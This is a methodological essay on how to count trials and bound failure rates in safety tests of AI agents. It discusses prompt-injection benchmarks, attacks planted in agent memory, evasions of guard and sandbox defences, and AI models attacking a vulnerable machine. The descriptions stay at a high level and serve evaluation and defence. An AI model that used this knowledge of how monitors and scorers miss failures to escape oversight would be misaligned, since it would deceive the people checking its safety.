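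Repeated runs still have some value when the aim is to cover new scenarios. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts, and three responses raised agreement to 95%. A second or third run will therefore sometimes correct a misleading first result, but a tester with a fixed budget will usually learn more from a new scenario.

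Human attackers create a similar dependence when they learn as they go. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. To run a second, testers have to start the whole procedure again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state.

Dependence can also affect the risk in use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that a limit on the average success rate of each step does not limit a sequence of steps as one might expect. Suppose a payment needs two approvals from the agent, and in 2% of sessions something puts the agent in a state where it approves everything. Each approval goes wrong 2% of the time. If the approvals were independent, an unauthorised payment would occur in 0.04% of sessions, but the actual rate is 2% because both approvals go wrong in the same sessions.

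### Zeros in published results

ZeroGate (Wang, 2026) is a software gate that checks a signed approval before it lets an agent carry out an action. It wrongly allowed none of the 1,360 test inputs it should have stopped. Wang's two-sided 95% interval for the failure rate has an upper bound of 0.282%.

The 1,360 inputs come from 68 templates, each written out for four kinds of action (payments, e-mail, software deployment and storage) and repeated five times with new request and session identifiers. The exact one-sided bound depends on which of these counts as a trial:

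| One trial is | Trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| An input | 1,360 | 0.22% |
| A template for one kind of action | 272 | 1.10% |
| A template | 68 | 4.31% |

Ordinary code makes the gate's decisions, so new identifiers are unlikely to change many of them. The first row is therefore hard to defend as a bound for new cases. Wang also warns that the templates are "strongly related" and that the interval is only descriptive. The same people wrote the cases, the expected answers and the policy. Even 4.31% would be a real bound only if the 68 templates were a random sample of the ways an action can be wrong, and nobody claims that they are.

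A published numerator and denominator can also use different units. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response. The rate per response is closer to what users experience.

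*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) includes a small audit of how AI developers report zeros. Singh looked for one claim from each of eight developers in documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Three of the claims include a count, and all three come from capability tests, in which the reassuring result is that the model cannot do the task.

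| Model | Reported result | Bound if each unit were an independent trial |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 attempts at one task | 25.9% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 tasks | 52.7% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 challenges | 20.6% |

Singh cautions that these units are not interchangeable. The o3-mini figure counts attempts at a single task, so it does not apply to other tasks. Anthropic counted a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. Four such tasks make 120 attempts, the same number as the payment agent's eligible attacks. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound is 2.47% for the average success rate per attempt on those four tasks, but 52.7% for a new task of the same kind. Google DeepMind allowed between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge, depending on its complexity.

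For four other developers (Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft), the claim Singh selected had no denominator, and the search found no suitable document for Mistral. The audit deliberately favoured early documents that reported zero or near-zero results, so it does not show how common it is to omit the denominator, and the same developers may give denominators elsewhere. A reader can learn very little from a claim like Microsoft's 0% defect rate for self-harm. If the company rounds to whole numbers, two failures in 500 trials would also be reported as 0%. Even with no failures, the upper bound is 26% after 10 independent trials and 0.03% after 10,000.

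## How to show that an attack family cannot produce the failure

The payment agent's 2.47% bound relies on the claim that none of the 240 excluded attacks could have caused a payment. The example was built to make this true. In a real evaluation, someone has to check it, because a mistake either dilutes the rate with harmless trials or hides a family of attacks that works.

### Five reasons for expecting no failures

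Testers who believe that a family cannot cause the failure usually have one of these reasons:

| Reason | Payment example | Leave the trials out? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers wrote the attack for another outcome | The attack asks for the system prompt | Not for this reason alone |
| The test harness lacks a tool or permission | The harness has no payment tool | Yes |
| The scorer could not record the failure | The transaction log is broken | Yes, as missing data |
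| The model lacks the skill | The agent cannot fill in the bank's form | No |
| The defence closes the path | A filter blocks every unapproved payee | No |

An attack's goal is weak evidence that it cannot produce the failure, because attacks have side effects. The loop attacks are meant to waste computing time, but on an account that allowed payments, an agent stuck in a loop might pay the same supplier twice. The definition of failure also matters. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses WASP, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. It counts an attack as successful if it diverts the agent from the user's task, even when the attacker's own goal is not reached. Under that rule, an attack with an impossible goal can still produce the failure.

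A missing payment tool is a much better reason, though the exclusion lapses if the company adds the tool.

Testers must also leave trials with a broken log out of the denominator. The agent may have made payments in those trials, so testers should mark them "not measured" rather than "no payment possible", then repair the log and rerun them.

A model's lack of skill tells us only about that model. In *SIR* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents that operate computers, the category of attacks that try to change permissions succeeded in 50% of cases on Claude 4.6, 17% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and none on Claude 4.8. Anyone who had tested only Claude 4.8 might have dropped the category as impossible. The zero is weak evidence even for Claude 4.8, because the three percentages are consistent with as few as six cases per model, and zero successes in six cases leaves an upper bound of 39% on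 the success rate. *Harness Matters* (2026) makes the general complaint that findings about the security of web agents are often tied to the agents tested.

Excluding attacks that a defence blocks would remove the defence's effect from the results. For example, if a company gave its agent a read-only account as a safeguard and testers counted only the attacks that could still succeed, they would have 0 failures in 0 trials.

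The read-only account in the original suite looks the same, but that restriction came only from the test setup, because customers would run the agent on an account that can pay. Testers therefore need to know whether a restriction belongs to the test or to the product. If it belongs to the product, they should judge eligibility with the restriction switched off.

Evidence that an attack family cannot produce a payment has to come mainly from how the test is built, because results alone cannot establish it. One payment proves that payments are possible, but after any number of trials without one, the upper bound on the payment rate is still above zero (2.47% after 120 trials).

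### Checking the harness

Inspecting a trial's design comes first because it doesn't require running any trials. *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) describes three conditions that a software test must meet to expose an artificial bug. The test must reach the altered code, change the program's state, and carry that change through to an output it can observe. Similarly, for an attack to produce a recorded failure, the hostile text must reach the model, the model must have some means of causing the failure, and the result must reach a record that the scorer reads. A trial is ineligible if its design rules out any of these conditions.

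For the second condition, testers should list the agent's tools, passwords and network connections and look for indirect routes to the failure as well as obvious ones. An agent with a read-only account and an e-mail tool could ask the accounts department to send the money. One with a command line might find a bank password in a file. Simulated tools need extra care. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that an environment imitated by a language model cannot reproduce every external side effect. It recommends publishing the agent's permissions, the harness version and the exact trust boundary (the line between what the system trusts and what it does not).

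The first condition can fail in less obvious ways. One of the user's tasks in WASP is to post a comment saying that someone is working on an issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the attacker's instructions. The study substitutes a task in which the agent must read the description to decide which of two comments to post. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that an agent in WASP may also seem to resist an attack only because following it is too much work. Neither problem makes a trial ineligible, since the agent might read the description anyway or do the work, so it is better to rewrite such trials than to exclude them.

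Next, testers can force the failure by hand. A tester uses the agent's own tools and account to make a payment that nobody approved, then checks the score. This is a positive control, a trial in which testers expect the failure and check whether it can occur and be recorded. If the money moves and the scorer reports it, the harness allows the failure. If the money moves and the scorer reports nothing, the scorer misses the failure. If the bank refuses the payment, that route cannot produce the failure, but another might.

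Forcing a payment shows whether the harness allows one, but not whether the attack could lead a model to make one. To check that, testers can run the attack family against an undefended agent that follows almost any instruction. If such an agent obeyed payment instructions half the time, the chance of seeing no payment in ten runs would be only about one in a thousand. The test is much weaker for payments that an attack causes as a side effect. If an extraction prompt caused a payment once in a hundred runs, ten runs would miss it about 90% of the time, so runs without a payment can support an inspection but not replace it.

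Finally, testers should keep running some trials from excluded families and reverse the exclusion if any of them produces the failure. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, runs each attack three times and reports how many attacks succeed at least once, at least twice and every time. The stricter counts help to show how reliable an attack is, but one success is enough to show that it can produce the failure. Testers then have to readmit every trial with the same setup, because adding only the successful one would make the family look far more dangerous than it is.

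### When the scorer misses the failure

A scorer can miss a failure even when the log records it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) uses the term "outcome validity" for the requirement that an evaluation gives a positive result if and only if the task succeeded.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined how well this holds in Garak, an open-source program that sends attack prompts to a language model and scores the replies. They ran 25 of its attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 prompts and replies. They scored every reply twice, once with Garak's own scorers, which mostly look for fixed words or patterns, and once with the language model Grok-4.1. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six categories.

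Erez and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.2, judge the replies in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier scores. Garak's scorers agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of replies, and Grok-4.1 agreed with it on 89%. In the Misleading category, Garak's scorer agreed on only 2%. GPT-5.2 is an imperfect reference, but it matched one researcher's labels on 93% of a sample of 200. Of the 14 disagreements, 10 were attacks it wrongly called successful and four were successes it missed.

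A scorer's accuracy does not show whether its errors are false reports of failure or missed failures, and only missed failures produce false zeros. If 1% of trials end in failure, a scorer that never reports one is 99% accurate. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) describes a rule-based scorer that missed a failure because it classified a reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, although the model was complying with the attack.

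Testers therefore need to know a scorer's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it records. If the sensitivity is s and the failure rate is p, an eligible attack leads to a recorded failure with probability s × p. When no failures are recorded, the usual bound applies to s × p, so the bound on p is the usual bound divided by s. A scorer that detects half of all unauthorised payments raises the payment agent's bound from 2.47% to 4.93%. If the scorer detects none, the trials give no bound on p.

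One recorded positive control shows only that s is above zero, so showing that s is high takes several. If testers force 20 varied payments and the scorer records them all, s is at least 83% at 97.5% confidence. The agent's clean record gives an upper bound of 3.03% at the same confidence, and dividing that by 0.83 gives an upper bound of 3.6%, with at least 95% confidence overall. However, the forced payments have to resemble those an attack would cause, because a scorer that catches 20 large transfers may still miss a small one split across two accounts.

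### Equivalent mutants

Software engineers have worked on a very similar problem for more than 40 years. In mutation testing, they make many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant, and a good set of tests should kill most mutants. But some changes cannot affect what the program does, such as replacing a number that is never negative with its absolute value. No test can kill the resulting mutants, which are called *equivalent*.

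DeMillo (1980), in *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance*, takes these mutants out of the denominator:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 72 of the remaining 90, the score is 72/90, or 80%. DeMillo proposed the score for software sales, where an impartial evaluator would tell the customer how well the vendor had tested the product. He considered it objective because the full set of mutants and the equivalent ones among them are settled beforehand.

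Settling the second set is hard because the problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. *Equivalent, Redundant, Trivial and Stubborn Mutants* (2016) derives this from Rice's theorem, a general result about what programs do, but a short argument also works. For any program Q, we can write a larger program that runs Q and then prints 0, and a mutant that prints 1 instead. A test can distinguish the two if Q finishes, but if Q runs forever, neither prints a result and they are equivalent. A procedure that always recognised equivalence would therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

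Inspection is still easy for many individual cases and for a harness with no payment tool or other route to the bank. It becomes much harder when the agent has a command line and can write its own programs.

In practice, a tester may never find out whether a surviving mutant is equivalent or merely hard to kill, as *Cerebro* (2021) observes. Its approximation is to run the developers' tests together with many automatically generated ones, and to assume that every mutant surviving all of them is equivalent. The same assumption would not work for an attack suite, because it would exclude every family with no failures, including the payment agent's invoice and e-mail attacks, and leave nothing to count.

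Equivalence also needs an exact definition. Kushigian and colleagues count a mutant as equivalent even if it takes ten times as long to produce the same value, because they consider only differences that a test can detect through the program's ordinary interfaces, without measuring time. In *LLMorpheus* (2024), two researchers labelled some mutants "unknown" because they could not tell what the developers had intended. One such mutant logged a message as a warning instead of an error. Evaluators of agents could use the same label when they cannot establish whether an attack family can produce the failure, instead of classifying it without evidence.

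### How often people misjudge equivalence

In *(Un-)Covering Equivalent Mutants*, Schuler and Zeller (2010) took 20 surviving mutants from each of seven Java programs. They classed a mutant as non-equivalent only after writing a test that killed it, and as equivalent when inspection showed that it could not affect the result. Of the 140 mutants, 63 (45%) were equivalent. Judging a mutant took 14 minutes and 28 seconds on average, and the slowest took 130 minutes.

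They estimate that only about 7% of *all* mutants were equivalent. The share is much higher among survivors because the tests had already killed many of the non-equivalent ones, and it rises further as the tests improve. Similarly, if an attack family produces no failures when strong attacks are run against an undefended agent, it probably cannot produce any. Against a well-defended agent, many families will produce no failures because the agent resisted them, which is another reason to check eligibility on an undefended agent.

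Kushigian and colleagues had four people judge 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects, which took over 160 hours. They found 215 equivalent mutants and needed further discussion for about 2% of the sample. Many equivalent mutants followed simple patterns, so the team wrote ten automatic checks for those patterns. On a larger set of 19 projects, the checks found 8,776 equivalent mutants in 325 seconds, which the team estimates was only about 29% of the total. Evaluators could likewise let software check lists of permissions and save human effort for indirect routes.

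Using a language model in place of such checks is riskier. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) found that a model could easily misjudge mutants as non-equivalent when their only change was added comments, which have no effect when a program runs. Deleting the comments first would avoid this error.

People also do badly when a judgement takes effort. Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, studied five years of a game played in a university course on software testing. Some students wrote mutants and others wrote tests to kill them. If a student's tests failed to kill a mutant, the student could challenge its author, who then had to write a test that killed it or concede that it was equivalent. The data cover 18,223 mutants of ten Java classes. To identify the equivalent ones, Straubinger and colleagues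 ran all the collected tests against each mutant, used two automatic detectors, and inspected a sample of the rest.

Players who wrote the mutants conceded 1,000 challenges, and in 658 of them the mutant was not equivalent. This error rate probably overstates how badly people judge equivalence, because the game stopped players from submitting new mutants until they had answered the challenge, and some may have conceded to save time. One Java class accounts for 379 of the errors. Without it, 279 of 566 concessions (49%) were wrong. When students stated in advance whether they meant a mutant to be equivalent, about 88% of their labels were correct.

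Straubinger and colleagues compare this with an early experiment on four COBOL programs, in which competent programmers judged 80% of mutants correctly. They called 12% of the killable mutants equivalent and 33% of the equivalent ones killable. (Only two programmers took part.)

Testers could adapt the game's challenge to attack suites. Before excluding a family, they could give someone who gains from proving them wrong a fixed budget to cause one failure with that family. A failure would show that the family can produce it, but if the challenger gave up, testers would still need the evidence from inspection to justify the exclusion.

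### What labelling errors do to the bound

Suppose testers label the 360 attacks on the payment agent one at a time and get 10% of the labels wrong. They would wrongly leave out 12 of the 120 eligible attacks and count 24 of the 240 ineligible ones.

| Labelling errors | Attacks counted | Published bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 2.47% |
| 12 eligible attacks left out | 108 | 2.74% |
| 24 ineligible attacks counted | 144 | 2.06% |
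| Both | 132 | 2.24% |

Counting ineligible attacks makes a clean record look stronger than it is. In a safety claim, this is more dangerous than leaving out eligible attacks, which makes the record look weaker. The two errors partly cancel here, but the suite has twice as many ineligible attacks as eligible ones, so the published bound is still too low. At the error rates from the COBOL experiment, testers would count about 185 attacks and publish a bound of 1.6%.

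The effect grows with the number of ineligible attacks. If the suite had 10,000 ineligible attacks and the same 120 eligible ones, a 10% error in both directions would raise the count to 1,108 and lower the bound to 0.27%.

Testers will usually label whole families, so they will make fewer but larger errors. Wrongly counting the extraction family gives 240 trials and a bound of 1.24%, while wrongly excluding the e-mail family leaves 60 trials and a bound of 4.87%. If each of the four labels has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 34%.

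When it is unknown whether a family can produce the failure, the cautious choice is to leave it out of the denominator but keep watching it for failures. Suppose the extraction harness had a hidden route to the bank, and one of the 120 prompts caused a payment. Adding the family back to the denominator would give 1 failure in 240 eligible attacks, with an upper bound of 1.96%. The bound was 2.47% before anyone found the payment, so discovering a failure would lower the pooled bound. Reporting extraction attacks separately, as 1 failure in 120 with an upper bound of about 3.9%, would avoid this.

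## Control trials, broken runs and exclusions made after the results

Testers also leave out trials for reasons unrelated to the attack family. Some trials contain no attack, some break down before they give a result, and some look unsuitable only after testers see the outcome.

### What control trials are for

The 240 ordinary tasks in the payment suite are negative controls. They measure how often the agent pays by accident and how often the scorer reports a payment that never happened. They normally stay out of the attack denominator because they would dilute it, as the extraction and loop trials do.

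Positive controls, such as the forced payments used to check a harness, do not count toward the failure rate because the testers arranged the outcome. If an agent had no failures in 120 attacks, adding 20 forced payments as failed trials would raise its failure rate to 14%, although it made none of those payments.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, used positive controls when they tested PromptGuard 2, a classifier that looks for hostile instructions in text. It flagged none of their five sample attacks but flagged all three controls, which were blatant jailbreak prompts. The classifier was therefore running, and a faulty installation does not explain the missed attacks. Counting the controls with the attacks would raise its detection rate from 0% to 38%.

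Ordinary tasks do belong in the calculation when the claim is about *all* use of the agent, but they need a weight that matches their share of that use. Suppose one task in a thousand contains an attack, and the agent makes an unauthorised payment in 10% of attacked tasks and 0.1% of ordinary ones. The rate over all tasks is

0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.11%,

and there are about ten accidental payments for every successful attack. For the original agent, which never failed, the upper bound on this overall rate is 1.24%, and it depends almost entirely on the 240 ordinary tasks. Dividing by all 360 eligible trials would give 0.83%, but that figure treats a third of the agent's work as hostile.

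### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

When a control trial ends in the failure, testers should compare it with the attack trials instead of adding it to them. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) makes this comparison by subtraction. Biswas tests detectors that screen documents for hidden instructions, and checks whether the instructions they miss would work by having two small language models summarize the documents. Some of the hidden instructions tell the model to use emoji or answer in another language, so a summary that contains an emoji or is not in English counts as a successful attack.

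A model may also use an emoji for no reason, so Biswas runs the same models on documents without the hidden instruction and subtracts the rate at which the same signs appear there.

Suppose 30 of 100 summaries contain an emoji with the instruction and 10 of 100 do without it. The instruction has raised the rate by 20 percentage points. That is not quite the same as saying that it works 20% of the time. About 10 of the 100 attacked summaries would have had an emoji anyway, so the instruction could make a difference only to the other 90, and it changed 20 of those, or 22%. In general, if a is the rate with the attack and b the rate without it, the attack changes the outcome in a share

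(a − b) / (1 − b)

of the runs that would otherwise have been clean. This assumes that an attack never prevents a failure that would have happened without it. The reasoning is the same as for the fooling rate of image classifiers, except that testers can check each image beforehand, whereas a model's stray emoji vary from run to run and testers can only estimate how common they are.

Subtracting an estimated control rate adds uncertainty. In the emoji example, the standard error is 4.6 points for the 30% alone and 5.5 points for the difference. With only ten control documents, one of which had an emoji, the standard error of the difference would be 10.5 points.

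Subtraction also leaves out failures that would have happened without an attack. If an agent makes unauthorised payments in 5% of attacked tasks and 2% of ordinary ones, the attacks add three percentage points, but customers under attack still lose money 5% of the time. A company should report both rates. If neither group had any failures, there is nothing to subtract. The payment agent's upper bounds are 2.47% for attacked tasks and 1.24% for ordinary ones, but the true rate for ordinary tasks may be zero, so the bound for attacked tasks stays at 2.47%.

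### Matched controls in HarnessSafe

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate set of controls in *HarnessSafe*, a benchmark of 328 cases. In each case, an attacker plants something in an agent's saved state, such as its memory, its skills or a shared file, and the agent comes across it later during a harmless task. For the controls, the researchers ran each case in five versions, using the coding agent Claude Code with the model Claude Haiku 4.5. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

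| Version | What the testers changed | Successful attacks in 279 cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | nothing | 72 | 25.8% |
| Clean source | replaced the attacker's text with harmless text | 1 | 0.4% |
| No persistence | blocked or removed the saved state | 7 | 2.5% |
| No trigger | replaced the later task with an unrelated one | 0 | 0.0% |
| Cleanup | cleaned the saved state before the later task | 5 | 1.8% |

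The clean-source version is an ordinary negative control, and subtracting its rate leaves 25.4 points. Zhang and colleagues trace its one "success" to a local marker that the scorer treats as a sign of harm, so it was probably a false alarm. The other three controls still contain the attacker's text. They test whether the attack works through the saved state and the later task, and the rate falls sharply when the testers remove either one.

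Pooling all five versions would give 85 successes in 1,395 trials, or 6.1%. That rate depends mainly on how many kinds of control the testers thought of.

The table covers only the 279 cases that had a valid result in all five versions. Zhang and colleagues dropped any other case from every row, so each comparison uses the same cases. Over the full benchmark, the same agent and model had a success rate of 24.7%, which is 81 of 328 if every case received a score. Zhang and colleagues call the rate over the shared cases the matched estimand, and warn that it is not directly comparable with the full-benchmark rate. The 24.7% is the figure to quote for the benchmark, but comparisons with the controls should use the 25.8% from the shared cases.

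A control is valid only if the testers actually made the change that defines it. If the cleanup script crashes and leaves the planted text in memory, the run is a full attack mislabeled as a control. About 74% of the full attacks failed anyway, so most such runs would look like evidence that cleaning works. Testers should confirm that the text is gone and mark the run invalid if it isn't, whatever the agent did next.

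### Runs that broke

A run that crashes before the agent reads the invoice ends without a payment, so a script that checks only for payments will record it as a pass. If 12 of the payment agent's 120 eligible attacks had crashed this way, the correct result would be 0 failures in 108 trials, not 120.

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four language models each try 100 times to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine. During Claude Sonnet 4's runs, its provider's servers were overloaded and returned error messages for 91 of 1,135 requests. Erdem's program recorded each error as a refusal by the model. These errors occurred in 42 of the model's 100 runs, so an early draft reported a refusal rate of 42%.

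In the logs, all 91 "refusals" were the same overload message, which arrived after about half a second, while real replies took 2.2 to 5.0 seconds. In one run, the model had already carried out four steps of the attack before the fifth request failed. Erdem withdrew the 42% figure, and no refusals by the model remained. Readers of the draft would have credited the model with a safety habit that it did not show in any of the 100 runs.

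The same errors distort the success rate. They cut short 39 runs, which were all of Claude's unsuccessful runs. Three other runs had an error and still succeeded.

| Runs counted | Full break-ins | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 61 | 61% |
| Without the 39 that errors cut short | 61 of 61 | 100% |
| Without all 42 that met an error | 58 of 58 | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 85 of its 100 runs, so it looks more reliable than Claude in the top row and less reliable in the other two. Erdem argues that the errors do not bias Claude's rates, because they were external and unrelated to the model's behaviour. That is a good reason to exclude the broken runs, but the published rates keep all 100 runs in the denominator and count the broken ones as unsuccessful, which lowers the rates.

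The last two rows agree only by luck. The study labels a run a server error only if it did *not* succeed, so dropping every run with that label removes failed break-ins but keeps successful ones that also met an error. Suppose 30 of 60 runs without an error succeed, as do 10 of 40 runs with one. Dropping only the 30 runs that met an error and did not succeed leaves 40 successes in 70 runs, or 57%, while the rate for runs without an error is 50%. It is sounder to exclude every run that met an error, whether or not it succeeded.

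Some unfinished runs are still valid trials. Singh and Srinivasa limited the agent to ten steps in one set of 300 runs, and 24 attack runs reached that limit. They were right to keep all 24 in the denominator, because every run had the same limit and how quickly an agent works is part of its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues instead remove runs from both the numerator and the denominator if the software worked but the model did not complete a necessary, harmless step. They never call these runs safe, but removing them makes the denominator depend on how competent the model is. This is a weakness, though they do publish the share of cases that each system's rate covers.

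### Best and worst cases

Before leaving a broken run out, testers should look for its outcome somewhere else. An agent might send the money and crash before its own log records the payment, but the bank's records would still show it. If no record survives, testers can at least work out how much the missing outcomes could matter. With x failures among n planned trials, m of which have no outcome, the rate over all planned trials lies between

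x/n, if none of the missing trials failed, and (x + m)/n, if all of them did.

Singh and Srinivasa's early pilot is a small example. They attacked a coding agent with hidden instructions to leak a secret or change a protected file, using seven attacks, each run twice against every defence. One defence combined three parts: a guard that checks each proposed action, a sandbox that restricts files and network access, and a mediator that sends approved messages out of the sandbox. Harm occurred in 2 of the 13 recorded runs against this defence, and the record of the fourteenth is missing. The observed rate is 15.4%, but the rate over all fourteen runs is either 2/14 (14.3%) or 3/14 (21.4%). The guard alone had harm in 2 of 14 runs, so the combined defence looks slightly worse on the observed rates only because a record is missing. A later pilot used the same tasks and has every record, but Singh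 and Srinivasa did not use it to fill the gap in the earlier one.

The ranges are much wider in a follow-up with a different guard, where 12 of the 80 runs have no score. This table shows the three defences those runs affect.

| Defence | Harmful among scored runs | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 4/8 = 50% | 4/12 = 33% | 8/12 = 67% |
| Guard and sandbox | 0/9 = 0% | 0/12 = 0% | 3/12 = 25% |
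| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2/7 = 29% | 2/12 = 17% | 7/12 = 58% |

With no defence, 10 of 12 attacks did harm. Each defence had fewer harmful runs than that, even in its worst case. The ranking of the defences is less certain. The sandbox alone had no harmful runs in 12 and no missing scores, so these results are no evidence that adding the guard helped. The ranges also account only for missing outcomes, not for chance variation, which is large with 12 runs.

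It is debatable whether these 12 outcomes should count as missing. The guard uses a language model to judge suspicious actions. In all 12 runs, the model used up its 256-token limit on reasoning before giving a verdict, so the guard blocked the action by default. If the product ships with that limit, customers will get the same default block, and testers could score each run by whether the secret leaked or the file changed. Singh and Srinivasa leave the runs unscored to avoid crediting the model with verdicts it never gave. When they replayed the same inputs with a limit of 2,048 tokens, its verdict was to block every time. This makes the best case more believable, but they do not substitute the replayed verdicts for the missing outcomes because they raised the limit after seeing the errors.

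The bounds should cover only trials that could have failed. HarnessSafe has a score for 202 of its 328 cases with the agent Kimi Code, and 18 of those attacks succeeded (8.9%). Of the 126 cases without a score, 85 needed features that Kimi Code does not support in a suitable form, which Zhang and colleagues determined before running anything. The other 41 dropped out later. If all 41 were attacks that could have succeeded, the failure rate is between 18/243 (7.4%) and 59/243 (24.3%). Treating the 85 as missing too would raise the upper bound to 44% by counting attacks that could not have been carried out.

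Worst-case assumptions about missing runs can be far-fetched, so it helps to work out how many of those runs would have to be successful attacks to change the conclusion. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 4 successful attacks in 316 scored cases, and Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-Sol had 13 in 328. Another 12 Claude Code cases have no score. Claude Code would have the higher count only if at least ten of those 12 were successful attacks, which is unlikely given that only about one in eighty of its scored cases was.

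A missing run matters more when no failures have been recorded. If the payment agent had no failures in 119 eligible attacks and one more run was missing, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.49% with that run left out, but about 3.9% if the run were included and had ended in a payment.

### Exclusions chosen after the results

In the earlier example, an agent made 12 unauthorised payments in 120 eligible attacks. Suppose its testers read the logs of those 12 runs and notice that the hostile message had no date in six of them. They decide that undated messages are unrealistic and drop the six runs. But half of all the messages had no date, including 54 of the 108 that the agent handled safely.

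| Trials excluded | Payments | Trials left | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 120 | 10% |
| The 6 undated messages that led to a payment | 6 | 114 | 5.3% |
| All 60 undated messages | 6 | 60 | 10% |
| 48 safe runs in which the agent "did not engage" | 12 | 72 | 17% |

The missing date had no effect on the agent. The rate fell by almost half because the testers looked for the defect only in the failures. A researcher who wants a new attack to look strong may be tempted to do the opposite and search the safe runs for reasons to discard them, as the last row shows.

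Repeating selected runs has the same effect as excluding them. If each attack has a 10% chance of success and 12 of 120 trials end in a payment, testers who rerun those 12 once and keep the new results can expect about one payment in 120, or 1%.

Applying an exclusion to every trial removes much of the problem, but not all of it. Suppose the testers can think of five harmless defects, each affecting a random half of the messages. Dropping every message with one particular defect leaves the rate at 10% on average. If the testers try each of the five exclusions separately and publish the lowest result, the average falls to about 7%, even though they could defend the exclusion they chose.

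A rule written before the first run guards against this kind of choice. Zhang and colleagues allow one scored attempt per case and never repeat a valid run because of how it ended. They allow a replacement only after a technical fault of a kind they listed in advance, such as a lost connection or a broken scorer, and only once they have fixed the cause. A rule written in advance can still be biased, for example if it drops unsuccessful runs with server errors but keeps successful ones. Testers also cannot foresee every fault, so when a new one occurs, someone who has not seen the outcomes should decide which runs it spoiled.

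Publishing a count of every exclusion, with its reason, guards against uneven use of the exclusion rule and against runs being dropped without being reported. Erdem's program deleted any run in which it could not recognise any stage of the attack, and tried again up to three times. The rule is reasonable, but deleting the logs destroys the evidence of how often it applied. Zhang and colleagues keep a record of each invalid attempt and the reason for replacing it. The count should be separate for each family and each defence, because exclusions tend to cluster. Singh and Srinivasa left 12 of the 80 runs in their follow-up unscored (15%), but five of those were among the 12 attacks on one defence.

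Even an honest exclusion can decide the result. A second analysis that includes every planned trial, with best and worst cases for missing outcomes, shows whether it did. If both analyses lead to the same conclusion, readers don't have to decide whether the exclusion was right. If they differ, as they do for Claude and Gemini in Erdem's study, the conclusion depends on how the excluded trials are counted.

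The same practice works when testers discover after the results that the scorer made mistakes. In another experiment, Singh and Srinivasa finalized the scoring program beforehand, and it found harm in two of six attacks on the guard alone. When they later decoded the messages the agent had sent, they found the secret in two more. They reported both the original 2 in 6 and the revised 4 in 6, so readers can see that the scorer missed half of the harmful runs.

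## Agent-security results counted in more than one way

Several recent tests of AI agents report enough counts for readers to calculate the failure rate over different sets of trials. Only some of their conclusions depend on which set is used.

### Attacks that never reached their position

MetaPI plants each attack at a particular place in the material an agent reads, such as the note on a payment or a line in a log file. Wang and colleagues choose that place from a harmless run of the same task. When they repeat the task with the attack and a defence in place, the agent may take a different route and never open that material. They therefore report two rates. If S of N attacks succeed, and the logs confirm that U attacks never reached their position, then

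net attack success rate = S / N,

effective attack success rate = S / (N − U).

An attack counts as successful if the agent asks for the harmful action with the right details, even if the action then fails. The table gives both rates for AppWorld (everyday tasks in consumer apps), VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). The published percentages and counts imply that N is 48, 85 and 45, respectively.

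| Defence | AppWorld net | AppWorld effective | VitaBench net | VitaBench effective | Terminal-Bench net | Terminal-Bench effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 24/41 = 58.5% | 45.9% | 39/83 = 47.0% | 44.4% | 20/38 = 52.6% |
| Sandwiching | 20.8% | 10/36 = 27.8% | 24.7% | 21/83 = 25.3% | 22.2% | 10/39 = 25.6% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 12/37 = 32.4% | 20.0% | 17/83 = 20.5% | 37.8% | 17/41 = 41.5% |
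| Meta-SecAlign | 2.1% | 1/4 = 25.0% | 11.8% | 10/28 = 35.7% | not available | not available |
| DataSentinel | 41.7% | 20/41 = 48.8% | 43.5% | 37/83 = 44.6% | 28.9% | 13/38 = 34.2% |
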